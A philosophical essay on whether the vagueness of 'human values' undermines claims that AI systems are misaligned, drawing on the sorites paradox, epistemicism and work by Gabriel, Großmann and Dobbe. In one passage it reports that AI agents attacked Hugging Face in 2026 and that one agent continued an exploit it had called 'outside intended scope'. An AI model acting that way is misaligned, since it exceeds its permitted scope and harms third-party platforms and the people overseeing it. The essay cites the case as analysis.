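# Vague Human Values and Clear Failures of AI Alignment

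## What it means for a value target to be vague

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Critics object that "human values" has no sharp boundary, and that without one there is no fact about whether an AI system has gone against them. The objection depends on whether one can clearly miss a target that has no sharp boundary. Philosophers have argued about a version of this question since the fourth century BC, using heaps of grain as their example. They call a word vague when it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary, as "heap", "tall" and "bald" do.

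### The target, the outcome and the system

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is getting values or principles into a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is deciding which values or principles those should be. Gabriel observes that "value" is itself a placeholder, since different researchers want AI to match people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or morals. These can easily differ, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted. The value target is whichever of these an AI system's conduct and its results must match for the system to be "aligned with human values".

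Value targets also differ in how demanding they are. Gabriel's minimalist conception of alignment ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and tries to avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist conception seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. The minimalist target is easier to hit but not obviously sharper, since "plausible" and "unsafe" have borderline cases too.

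*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79 per cent neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 91 per cent don't name a particular group of people whose values they have in view. The 79 per cent figure is uncertain. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer to that question about 75 per cent of the time, and their kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, though kappa tends to be low when most answers fall on one side. In any case, a missing definition is a different defect from an unclear boundary. People use the word "heap" well without defining it, and a careful definition could still leave every borderline case unresolved.

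The philosopher Travis LaCroix would rather drop the talk of "human values". As Nyrup (2026) describes his account in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, alignment problems arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system. The system may work from a poor proxy for what the person wants, the person may know too little about the system, or several people with different objectives may be relying on it at once. Nyrup welcomes the part about proxies but doubts that delegation covers every harm LaCroix wants to include. For example, a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips never delegated anything. LaCroix's proposal narrows down whose objectives count, but the target can still be vague, because an objective such as "find me a reliable supplier" also has borderline cases.

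Discussions of misalignment also conflate outcomes with the systems that cause them, so it helps to use separate terms. An outcome is a hit if it meets the value target and a miss if it doesn't. "Aligned" and "misaligned" describe systems, and a misaligned system is one whose aims or conduct lead to misses. Großmann (2026) separates the two in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000, and Transformers later caused severe harm. The system behaved well by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but it would count as misaligned under a rule that infers misalignment from eventual results.

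A miss is evidence that a system is misaligned, but it doesn't settle the question. Whether an outcome is a miss can be vague, and so can whether a system is misaligned. If an agent wipes a customer's database once in ten million runs, that is a clear miss, but one might still hesitate to call the agent misaligned.

### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even to someone who knows all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. Each method settles some doubts that the previous one left open. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry would settle the matter.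 A man 1.8 metres tall is an absolute borderline case of "tall", because measuring him more precisely would not settle whether the word applies.

Most philosophers accept that there are cases one must class as borderline, though Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, and Crispin Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases at all. If there are such cases, a clear miss is an outcome that fails the value target and is not a borderline case of failing it. The word "clear" is itself vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, but some cases are still clear, just as noon is clearly day even though nobody can say exactly when day gives way to twilight.

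Vague words seem to put up with small changes. Take one grain from a heap and a heap remains. Wright's name for this is tolerance, the principle that a tiny change never makes the difference between a word's applying and not applying. It sounds innocent. Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle that shows otherwise, the sorites paradox (*soros* is Greek for "heap"). The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry goes like this:

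- Premise: 1 grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- Premise: If 1 grain does not make a heap, then 2 grains do not.
- Premise: If 2 grains do not make a heap, then 3 grains do not.
- (The premises continue in this way, one grain at a time.)
- Premise: If 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then 1,000,000 grains do not.
- Conclusion: 1,000,000 grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q", and applies it 999,999 times. Every premise after the first is an instance of tolerance. The argument works equally well in reverse, from the premise that a million grains make a heap to the conclusion that a single grain does.

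Any word can replace "heap" if it has a sorites series, which is a row of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from a clear case of the word to a clear non-case. Such series are common in everyday life. Dorothy Edgington gives the examples of an unwelcome task that might as well wait until tomorrow and a dieter for whom one more chocolate makes no difference.

The obvious reply is that tolerance must be false, because it leads to a falsehood. The logician George Boolos noticed that the long chain isn't needed to show this, since tolerance about "child" directly implies that if a one-day-old human being is a child, then so is one who is 36,500 days old. The trouble is that, in ordinary logic, rejecting tolerance means accepting that some single day makes the difference, so there is a last day of childhood.

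Philosophers have proposed three kinds of solution. Epistemicists deny tolerance and accept the consequence that vague words have sharp boundaries, which they say we cannot know. Others revise the notion of truth. Supervaluationists count a vague sentence as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, meaning every way of making the word exact that respects its clear cases and its accepted connections with other words. They also reject tolerance, but deny that any particular grain marks the boundary. Degree theorists let a sentence be partly true. Finally, a few philosophers, including Peter Unger in 1979, have argued that vague words such as "child" strictly speaking apply to nothing, however useful it is to talk as if they did. If the same were true of "misaligned", every charge of misalignment would be empty.

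### Five things that are not vagueness

People who call "human values" vague are often complaining about something other than vagueness. Such mix-ups are common. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that earlier studies in their field defined those three terms in contradictory ways. Großmann argues that alignment is ill-defined because it is hard to choose a target, it is hard to find out what people want and what actions will lead to, and the target moves. A target with sharp boundaries could have all of these problems.

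An ambiguous word has several meanings, whereas a vague word can have just one. The online post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good, and leaves open which humans it refers to. Suppose a user wants an AI assistant's help humiliating a former business partner. Helping meets the target if "human values" means this user's desires, but not if it means shared morality. It makes sense to ask someone who uses the phrase which they meant. Asking can't settle vagueness in the same way, because a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Many words are both ambiguous and vague, as Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) show with "harmful" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if we specify emotional harm, it is often unclear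 whether a particular remark caused any. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness is itself open to argument, since David Lewis thought of vagueness as a sort of ambiguity among many precise, closely similar meanings.

An instruction can be general without being vague. If an AI agent is told to spend no more than 100 dollars on any purchase, the rule covers groceries, software and train tickets, and it is clear whether each purchase complies. An instruction to make "no unreasonable purchases" is about as general, but it is also vague, because some purchases are neither clearly reasonable nor clearly unreasonable. In everyday speech "vague" often just means "too general", and I suspect much of the complaint that "human values" is vague is that the phrase gives engineers too little guidance.

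Vagueness differs from ignorance, which more facts would remove. In an example of Großmann's, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, while a pathogen that nobody has noticed relies on a closely related binding in the wild. Whether the help is desirable depends partly on this unknown fact, so finding the pathogen would reduce the doubt. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) gives a test for telling vagueness and ignorance apart. We learn roughly how tall Ethel is if we are told that she is borderline short, but nothing about her height if we are told only that it is unknown whether she is short. Epistemicists class vagueness as a kind of ignorance, but one that no inquiry could cure, so even they can distinguish the pathogen case from the question of how many grains make a heap.

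People can also disagree about a case that none of them finds borderline. Suppose a chatbot helps a novelist write a savage satire of a religion. One reader is certain that this violates human values, and another is certain that it doesn't. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a language model grades a policy statement from 1 to 7 by how much people with different values and jobs would disagree over whether concrete actions fit it. The model has to treat that disagreement as separate from how vague the wording is.

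Disagreement is therefore only indirect evidence of vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a test in which a panel of language models applied the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The panel split on what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85 per cent of scenarios. But the judges were models, and a split can come from different readings of the phrase, different guesses about consequences or different moral views as easily as from unclear boundaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves interpret the split as a sign that several moral positions are defensible.

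Inconsistency, finally, is a conflict between demands that may each be clear. A hospital's AI assistant has orders never to lie to patients and never to distress them, and a patient asks it whether she is dying. Both orders clearly apply, but the assistant cannot obey both. *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains such conflicts using Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function (a single scale that ranks every outcome) can represent human values completely. Lacking a common measure is milder than a contradiction, because it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked but ranks no pair both ways. How much either would damage the notion of misalignment is a separate question from vagueness.

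### A row of futures from F0 to F1000

An invented example, a row of 1,001 possible futures from F0 to F1000, separates vagueness from these other problems. Nearly everyone would call F0 good, and in F1000 AI has killed everyone. Each future keeps all the losses of the one before it and adds one small loss, such as AI taking over one more kind of decision that people used to make, a little less privacy, or the death of someone who would otherwise have lived. Because the losses accumulate, the row runs from better to worse even if nobody can weigh a lost freedom against a lost life.

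A thousand steps is too few. If the deaths of some eight billion people were spread evenly over them, each step would add eight million deaths, which is not a small loss. The thousand stands for however many steps it takes to keep each loss small, and anyone who finds a step too big can split it.

Suppose one person judges the row. She knows every fact about every future, uses one fixed meaning of "human values", and has values that don't conflict. She calls F0 a hit and F1000 a miss. Somewhere in the middle, perhaps around F400, she no longer knows which to call a future, even though she has no facts left to learn and is the only judge.

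Tolerance causes the same problem here as it did with the grain. F0 is a hit, and one small loss never turns a hit into a miss, so every future in the row is a hit, including F1000, in which everyone is dead. Starting from the other end, F1000 is a miss, and undoing one small loss never turns a miss into a hit, so every future is a miss, including F0, which nearly everyone would call good.

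## The view that a target without a boundary cannot be missed

Nobody can point to the step in the row of futures where a hit turns into a miss. A sceptic can build a case against the whole notion of misalignment on that fact:

1. To call an AI system misaligned is to say that its aims or conduct lead to outcomes that fail to meet human values.
2. This states a fact only if "meets human values" marks a distinction, meaning that it applies to some possible outcomes and not to others.
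3. A phrase marks a distinction only if there is a boundary between the things it applies to and the things it doesn't.
4. "Meets human values" has no boundary. No future between F0 and F1000 is the last one that meets human values.
5. So "meets human values" marks no distinction, and there is no fact about whether any AI system is misaligned.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Epistemicists reject step 4, since they think the boundary exists but we cannot know where it is, though many other philosophers accept something like it. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is appealing partly because of the word "target". An archer misses when the arrow lands outside the target, and a target without an edge seems to have no outside.

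Step 3 also has a short proof. Suppose that whenever one future in the row meets human values, its neighbours do too. Then F0 has the same status as F1, F1 has the same status as F2, and after a thousand steps F0 has the same status as F1000. So if "human values" has no boundary in this sense, either the good future and the one in which everyone is dead both meet human values, or neither does.

### Critics of "human values" who stop short of the conclusion

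The writers on AI who come closest to this argument mostly have other complaints about "human values". Matthew Barnett attacks the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI, which he breaks into four claims. There is such a thing as human values, people broadly share them, it would be catastrophic if AIs lacked them, and they are such a narrow target that AIs will lack them unless people make an exceptional effort. Barnett thinks that no single reading of "human values" makes the four claims fit together:

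- If human values are what individuals pursue in their own lives, such as wealth and status for themselves and their families, then people don't share them. Almost everyone alive a century ago is dead, so on this reading the mere passage of time has already been a catastrophe.
- If human values are the laws and norms that let people live together, such as the bans on murder and theft, then the target isn't narrow. Even aliens might arrive at a ban on theft.
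- If human values are the languages, tastes and customs that set cultures apart, then it isn't obvious that losing them would be catastrophic.

This is a complaint about ambiguity, and each of Barnett's readings will have both borderline and clear cases. A ban on murder may be a wide target, but an AI that murdered people would still miss it, and Barnett grants that such AIs are possible. One reader objected that AIs might have a ban on murder that doesn't cover humans, much as the human ban has never covered animals. Barnett finds this unlikely for AIs that learn from human data and take over human jobs. Barnett and the reader disagree about how likely this outcome is, but neither doubts that it would be a failure.

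Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, says that values are vague. He adds that "alignment" is the wrong word because it implies that there is something to align with, and nobody can rigorously define a unique set of values. But he proposes his own standard, "bounded alignment", which an AI agent meets if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. "Almost always", "acceptable" and "almost everyone" are all vague, but the standard is still usable, and an agent that killed everyone would plainly fail it.

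*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets a test that sounds closer to step 3. To serve as a target, values must be clear enough for people to judge a language model's behaviour by them. One-word values such as "freedom" mostly fail this test, and so, presumably, does the suggestion that an AI should "always do the right thing". But this clarity comes in degrees, and a value can be clear enough for nearly every case a chatbot meets without having a sharp boundary.

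Großmann comes closest to the sceptic's conclusion, since he holds that alignment is not well defined. But part of his worry points the opposite way from step 5. If people work out what they intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and "misaligned" becomes a catch-all word for failure. He proposes fixing the target in advance. For a narrow task, developers can do this with a list of approved actions. They can also use examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, as they do for toxic language, which lets them fix a target without drawing a boundary around it.

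Another way to avoid the problem is to stop asking which values are correct. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines misalignment as what results when an AI system has mis-specified objectives or has different information from the people it acts for. This definition avoids the phrase "human values", but "mis-specified" has borderline cases too.

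### Hard choices about what is safe

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, deal with vagueness at more length. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot remove the vagueness of "safe". In their view, existing work on AI safety and ethics has unreflectively taken over three theories of vagueness. They pair each theory with an attitude to values and with the kind of feedback that its adherents look for:

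| Theory of vagueness | Attitude to values | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: some exact number of grains makes a heap, whether or not anyone knows it | Metanormativism: of two options, one is always better or they are equal, though we may not know which | Preference learning: infer what people want from what they choose |
| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one definition of "heap" over another | Value pluralism: no single scheme can capture everything people value | Refusal: reject the system outright |
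| Semantic indeterminism: "heap" is only as definite as a community's agreement about it | Fuzziness: the lines between different ways of talking are blurred | Equitable outcomes: measure and reduce bias between groups |

These pairings are loose. Someone could believe that "heap" has an exact boundary and still want to ban facial recognition. Dobbe and colleagues also describe epistemicism slightly inaccurately. They suggest that more information may help to reveal the boundary, but Timothy Williamson, epistemicism's best-known defender, says that we cannot find out where it lies. And they use "vagueness" for any lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe, which includes mere disagreement between groups.

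They recommend that developers seek all three kinds of feedback and leave room for dissent, because where to draw the line is partly a political choice. This doesn't imply that nothing is unsafe. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) discuss a test of Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group. The ACLU compared photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos, and 40 per cent of the wrongly matched members were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a high-risk task. The two sides disagreed about whether Rekognition was safe, and Dobbe and colleagues are probably right that no formula would have settled it. But Amazon's reply explained why there were so many false matches, and nobody claimed that the members of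 Congress really were the people in the arrest photos.

### Frege's demand and its descendants

Step 3 follows an older view in logic. In 1903 the German logician Gottlob Frege demanded that a concept be defined so that every object either falls under it or does not. He compared a concept to an area on a plane and held that an area without a sharp edge isn't really an area. Frege wanted a language fit for mathematical proof, in which a single undecided case can spoil a general law. Bertrand Russell shared this ideal. According to Wright (1976), in *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox*, they held that the vaguer a language is, the further it falls short of what logic requires. Wright adds that philosophers have since stopped regarding the vagueness of ordinary language as a defect.

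Dummett (1975), in *Wang's paradox*, drew a more dramatic conclusion, calling the use of vague predicates "intrinsically incoherent" (quoted in Wright 2007, *Wang's Paradox*). The paradox, named after the logician Hao Wang, is a sorites about numbers: 0 is small, and if a number is small then so is the next one, so every number is small. Dummett's claim covers only words whose vagueness comes from differences too small to notice, so it gives the sceptic only limited support. In a long row of colour patches, for example, each patch may look the same as the next although the two ends look quite different. If "looks red" must apply to any patch that looks just like a red one, the rule for using the words leads to contradictions.

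The futures from F0 to F1000 don't fit this pattern. Anyone who reads descriptions of F412 and F413 can see the difference between them, such as one more kind of decision that AI now makes, but not whether it is enough to turn a hit into a miss. So Dummett's argument doesn't apply to "misaligned" without a further premise. Wright rejects the argument even for "looks red". He thinks competent use of such words is in a sense unprincipled, because speakers react to each case as it comes and aren't following a rule that could contradict itself.

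Other philosophers accept the paradox and its consequences. Peter Unger holds that vague words, strictly speaking, apply to nothing, and he uses a stone to argue for this. If removing one atom from a stone always leaves a stone, then there is still a stone when no atoms are left. Since that is absurd, Unger concluded that there was never a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, to avoid contradicting himself, he accepts the sorites that starts from "one grain is not a heap" but rejects the starting premise of the one that runs the other way.

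Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, defend a revised version of Frege's position, which they call semantic nihilism and admit is now rarely defended. On this view, we must eliminate vagueness before we can apply notions such as truth. Many precise meanings would fit a vague word's use about equally well, and nothing determines which one it has. A vague sentence therefore isn't strictly true or false, whether it is "F1000 fails to meet human values" or "there is a tree in the garden".

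### The sorites run on "misaligned"

Tolerance made every future in the row a hit when the reasoning started from F0, and a miss when it started from F1000. The word "misaligned" has the same problem. Suppose there are 1,001 AI systems, each of which aims at a different future in the row and brings it about, so A0 produces F0 and A1000 kills everyone. An auditor must judge each system in order, which philosophers call a forced march. If one small loss never makes the difference, an auditor who starts by judging A0 aligned will end up judging A1000 aligned, and one who starts by judging A1000 misaligned will end up judging A0 misaligned.

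A sceptic who says that no AI system is misaligned accepts the argument from A0 but rejects the argument from A1000. Both arguments rely on tolerance, and "A1000 is misaligned" is at least as secure a premise as "A0 is not misaligned". Accepting both arguments implies that every system is both misaligned and not misaligned, and parallel arguments would imply similar contradictions about heaps, bald men and rich people.

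Unger's selective approach does not help the sceptic either, because the result depends on which phrase one applies it to. If "misaligned" applies to nothing, then A1000 is not misaligned. But if "meets human values" applies to nothing, then every outcome is a miss, and A0 is misaligned along with all the others. Vagueness gives no reason to start with one phrase rather than the other, so anyone who hopes to use it to show that AI systems are not misaligned has to choose the phrase that gives that result.

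### Everest, trees and flowers

The argument fails because "no boundary" can mean two things. In the strict sense, it means that no two neighbours in the row differ in status. Step 3 is then correct, as the proof showed, but step 4 becomes the claim that F0 and F1000 have the same status. Anyone who thinks one is good and the other terrible has no reason to accept that. In the looser sense, "no boundary" means that the line doesn't clearly fall between any particular pair of neighbours. Step 4 is then plausible, but the proof of step 3 no longer works. Judging the futures one by one supports only the looser claim.

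Mount Everest has no boundary in the looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a line from the summit to the valley floor, followed a millimetre at a time, with no clear point at which the mountain stops. The valley floor still isn't on Everest, and a climber who sets out for the summit and ends up in Kathmandu has missed the mountain. If step 3 ruled this out, it would also imply that health, trees and heaps do not exist. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury goes further and calls vague words boundaryless. He compares falling under such a word to being drawn towards a magnetic pole, whereas Frege's model is more like sorting things into pigeonholes.

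A determined sceptic can accept all this and say that, strictly speaking, there are no trees or healthy people either. But then vagueness is no more of a problem for "misaligned" than it is for "alive". An AI that poisoned a city would be misaligned as surely as its victims were dead, and concern about AI requires no more than that.

Sceptics might reply that trees are different, because people learn what a tree is from things they can point to. In an online discussion of this comparison, one alignment researcher claimed that "human values" refers to a pattern in the world as naturally as "flower" does. Another doubted it, because people can have a label that matches no real pattern, and asked whether an acorn is a tree, or a seedling, or a felled trunk without its bark. Cultures would answer differently, and so might one person on different days.

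The defender answered that a concept can have an exact centre and an unclear edge. Statisticians can describe a cluster of data points exactly, say as a bell curve with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08, and still be unsure whether some outlying points belong to it. They would be sure that a point at 20 does not, because it lies more than eleven standard deviations from the mean. Children also learn "tree" from far too few examples to teach them an exact boundary.

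The doubter agreed that trees exist but pointed out that what a learner takes from a few examples depends partly on the learner, so an AI could learn a slightly different pattern from the one people had in mind. This objection is fair. "Human values" is also a harder case than "tree", since the defender admitted that it is too abstract for the simplest test, in which two people separately point to the same thing. The example of "tree" shows that people can learn a word from clear cases without a boundary. Whether "human values" has clear cases as firmly settled as those of "tree" depends on how far people agree about them.

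Clear cases occur in practice. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as stating that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the agents should continue, since the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. "Intended scope" must have many borderline cases, but the agent's own output described this exploit as outside it.

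Semantic nihilism still leaves room for such judgements. Braun and Sider think that speakers usually ignore vagueness, and that this is harmless when a sentence is true on every reasonable way of making it precise. "F1000 fails to meet human values" passes that test, though "F400 fails to meet human values" probably doesn't. Supervaluationists would call the first sentence true. Braun and Sider would not, but their view still allows people to assert it and act on it. Teller (2016), in *Modeling Truth*, agrees with them that almost nothing we say is literally true in the exact sense, and treats exact truth as a useful idealisation.

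### What survives of the objection

The sceptic is right about the middle of the row. The auditor cannot tell from the phrase "human values" whether A400 is misaligned, and anyone who confidently certifies or condemns it claims more than the phrase supports.

Frege's demand for sharp boundaries also applies in engineering. A reward function, which scores outcomes so that an AI system can learn to produce better ones, has to give F400 and F401 either the same score or different scores. A filter has to either block a reply or let it through. "Human values" doesn't settle every such case, so somebody has to choose, and Dobbe and colleagues are right that formalism can't make that choice. Two careful teams could score the middle futures quite differently without either misreading "human values", but a team that gave F1000 a high score would have made a mistake.

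These replies work only if "meets human values" has clear cases at both ends. If every future in the row were borderline, the phrase would not distinguish between them, and the comparison with Everest would fail. But that is far more indeterminacy than the lack of a sharp boundary implies.

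## The view that the boundary is sharp but unknowable

Epistemicists reject step 4 of the sceptic's argument. They think some future in the row is the last hit and the next is the first miss, though nobody can find out which future that is. The standard defence of this view is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994).

### The argument from logic

F0 is a hit and F1000 is a miss. By the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true, each future between them either is a miss or isn't. So there must be a first miss in the row after F0, say F612. F611 is then a hit, which means one small loss made the difference, and tolerance is false. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) sets out the same reasoning for heaps. The argument needs only classical logic, the kind mathematicians use, and people are often drawn to epistemicism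 because they want to keep that logic.

Tolerance only just fails, since only one of the thousand steps changes the status of a future. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, suggests that people hear tolerance as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which one person with eleven toes doesn't refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this as a full explanation, because logic students still find the paradox compelling after a teacher has corrected the loose reading. But Watson (2026) argues that intuition never supported more than the loose reading, so epistemicists can keep the intuition. Williamson and Sorensen accept the loss of tolerance as a drawback of their view.

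A critic could block the argument by saying that some sentences about the middle of the row are neither true nor false. Williamson replies that this is contradictory. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, lays out the reasoning, which runs as follows for a borderline future such as F620:

1. Suppose that "F620 is a miss" is not true, and that "F620 is not a miss" is not true either.
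2. "F620 is a miss" is true if and only if F620 is a miss, and "F620 is not a miss" is true if and only if F620 is not a miss.
3. So F620 is not a miss, and it is also not the case that F620 is not a miss.

Line 3 is a contradiction. If line 2 holds, then nobody can consistently assert that a borderline sentence lacks a truth value.

But line 2 depends on what "true" means. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field distinguishes a weak sense, in which "it is true that P" amounts to "P", from a strong sense, in which it means that P is determinately the case. A critic who means the strong sense will reject line 2, because even if "F620 is a miss" is not true in that sense, it doesn't follow that F620 is not a miss. This critic has to explain "determinately" without referring to what people can find out, and Field admits that this is hard. Others can avoid the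 contradiction by declining to call the sentence either true or untrue. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'The Denial of Bivalence Is Absurd'*, also find the argument unconvincing.

So the contradiction doesn't settle the matter, and the case for epistemicism depends on whether it has fewer drawbacks overall than its rivals. It leaves logic and the ordinary notion of truth unchanged, whereas its rivals have to change at least one of them. Domosławski reports an epistemicist reply to people who find sharp boundaries implausible: we are better at logic than at philosophy, so we should trust the logic.

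### Margins for error along the row

The judge in the original example knows every fact about every future. If the line falls between F611 and F612, it is odd that she can't see it.

In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu explains the usual answer by starting from our limited ability to tell similar cases apart. Someone judging the height of a 20-metre tree by eye may know that it is over 15 metres but not that it is over 19.9 metres. A 19.8-metre tree would have looked the same, so a belief that this one is over 19.9 metres would be right only by luck. Knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that a person can know something is true only if it is also true in all sufficiently similar cases.

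This doesn't quite fit the judge, who can tell F611 from F612 but has trouble with the meaning of the words. Domosławski explains that, for epistemicists, a vague word could easily have had a slightly different meaning, because slightly different use would have shifted it without speakers noticing. If people had used the words a little differently, the first miss might have been F600 or F630, and the judge would have sorted the futures just as she does now.

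Suppose that the first miss is F612 and that her judgement is reliable only to within 40 steps. In other words, the line could easily have fallen up to 40 steps either way, which would have made the first miss any future from F572 to F652. (The numbers are invented, and they put the doubtful stretch further along the row than F400.) The row then divides like this:

| Futures | Status | Can the judge know it? |
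|---|---|---|
| F0 to F571 | Hits | Yes |
| F572 to F611 | Hits | No |
| F612 to F651 | Misses | No |
| F652 to F1000 | Misses | Yes |

F652 is a miss wherever the line falls within those 40 steps, so she can know that it is a miss. F651 is a miss too, but it would have been a hit if the first miss had been F652, so a belief that it is a miss isn't secure enough to be knowledge. By the same reasoning, she can know that F571 is a hit but not that F572 is. She therefore can't classify the eighty futures from F572 to F651, although each of them is in fact a hit or a miss.

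On this view, a clear miss is one that can be known to be a miss, which here means any future from F652 onwards. The boundary of "clear" is then also unknowable. To know that she knows a future is a miss, the judge needs a second margin of 40 steps, which takes her to F692, and each further level of knowledge requires another 40. Even at F1000 she has only nine levels, because a tenth would require F1012. A tenth level would have little use, and a fixed margin is a simplification, but the example shows how epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness in the same way as ordinary vagueness.

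Near the boundary, a system can therefore be aligned or misaligned without anyone being able to know which. Among the AI systems A0 to A1000, each of which produces the future with its number, A611 is aligned and A612 is misaligned, but no auditor can know either fact. An auditor who passes every system except those known to be misaligned will pass forty misaligned ones, A612 to A651. An auditor who fails every system except those known to be aligned will fail forty aligned ones, A572 to A611. More testing won't help, because tests show what a system does, which the auditor already knows.

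### What could put the line at F612

Epistemicists say that how people apply a word, and how they would apply it in other circumstances, together fix its exact meaning and so its boundary, but in ways too complex for anyone to trace. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes Williamson as holding that the whole language has only one correct sharp interpretation.

Many philosophers find this unbelievable. Speakers have never considered most of the cases, disagree about many others and change their minds, and it is hard to see how such usage could select F612 over F613. In *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021), Wright writes that the idea may strike one as "the merest superstition". He also calls it ad hoc, since the only reason to accept it is that it helps with the sorites. In his view, margins for error may explain why nobody could find a sharp boundary if there is one, but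 they give no reason to think there is one.

Field has a different objection. He calls epistemicism "beyond belief" because it blurs the distinction between questions whose answers we can't find out and questions that have no answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous. But Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there wasn't, and physicists have treated this as a real disagreement. We may never be able to learn the details of the inside of a particular black hole, but nobody doubts that they exist. Field can't believe there is a hidden fact of that kind about whether a moderately wealthy man is "rich." Whether F620 is a miss looks more like the question about the wealthy man than the one about the black hole.

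Epistemicists can reply that their opponents have a similar problem. Someone who says that use determines only that the first miss lies somewhere between F572 and F652 is still claiming that use fixes two exact boundaries. This is a good reply to anyone who believes in a borderline zone with sharp edges, but it is weaker against those who think the edges are vague too. They have to explain how the edges can be vague, but they haven't credited speakers with any hidden precision.

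### Whether moral words are different

The charge of incredibility has less force when the world itself supplies the boundary. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives the example of "orangutan". If orangutans form a natural kind with an exact membership, people who use the word roughly for those animals may refer to that kind without knowing where it ends. Robust moral realists, who think that moral facts are part of the structure of the world and independent of what anyone thinks, can likewise say that people's rough use of "wrong" refers to a property with an exact boundary.

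This option isn't open to those who think that values depend on people's attitudes or conventions. Dougherty notes that, for them, a sharp boundary for "good" is about as hard to believe in as one for "bald". "Human values" usually means something that depends on people, such as what they want or would endorse on reflection. So the more believable form of epistemicism is available only if the target of alignment is moral truth rather than what humans value.

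Epistemicism raises difficulties even for robust realists. Suppose you have promised to be at a restaurant by seven. On this view, there is an exact number of cents beyond which you no longer have to spend more on a taxi to keep your promise, and no amount of reflection would reveal it. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, hold that a moral fact must be able to guide action, and a fact nobody can know can't do that. Constantinescu quotes the realist Russ Shafer-Landau, who accepts some unknowable moral truths but thinks epistemicism requires implausibly many.

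Dougherty also points out that epistemicism makes permissibility depend on tiny differences. If some number of milliseconds of pleasure is just enough to compensate a person for a broken toe, then one millisecond less makes breaking it wrong. He concludes that epistemicists may have to treat the line between permissible and wrong acts as less important than people usually think. This seems acceptable for the row of futures. F611 is a hit and F612 is a miss, but they differ by only one small loss, so it would be strange to react to them very differently.

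Constantinescu argues that vagueness creates a dilemma for moral non-naturalists. They believe that moral properties are independent of minds, can't be reduced to natural properties and give reasons to everyone. In his example, a psychotherapist named Abe has promised a weekend to his family when a distressed patient, Ben, asks to see him. Spending one hour with Ben is clearly permissible, and spending eight hours clearly isn't. The non-naturalist must then say whether the property of permissibility is itself vague or sharp.

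- Suppose it is vague. Then either speakers' conventions help to constitute it, which makes it depend on minds, or it covers a blurred range of more specific properties, in which case it seems reducible to them.
- Suppose it is sharp and the line falls at exactly four hours. Then Abe does wrong if he stays one nanosecond longer. He has a moral reason to leave by then, but nobody could know it, however much their reasoning improved. Constantinescu doubts that a consideration nobody could ever use to justify anything is a reason at all.

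A non-naturalist might answer that an ideal moral judge could tell where the boundary is. Constantinescu imagines such a judge, Mia, who has to praise Abe for leaving a nanosecond before the limit and blame him for leaving a nanosecond after it. He thinks this gets morality wrong, because a large moral difference requires a large difference in the underlying facts.

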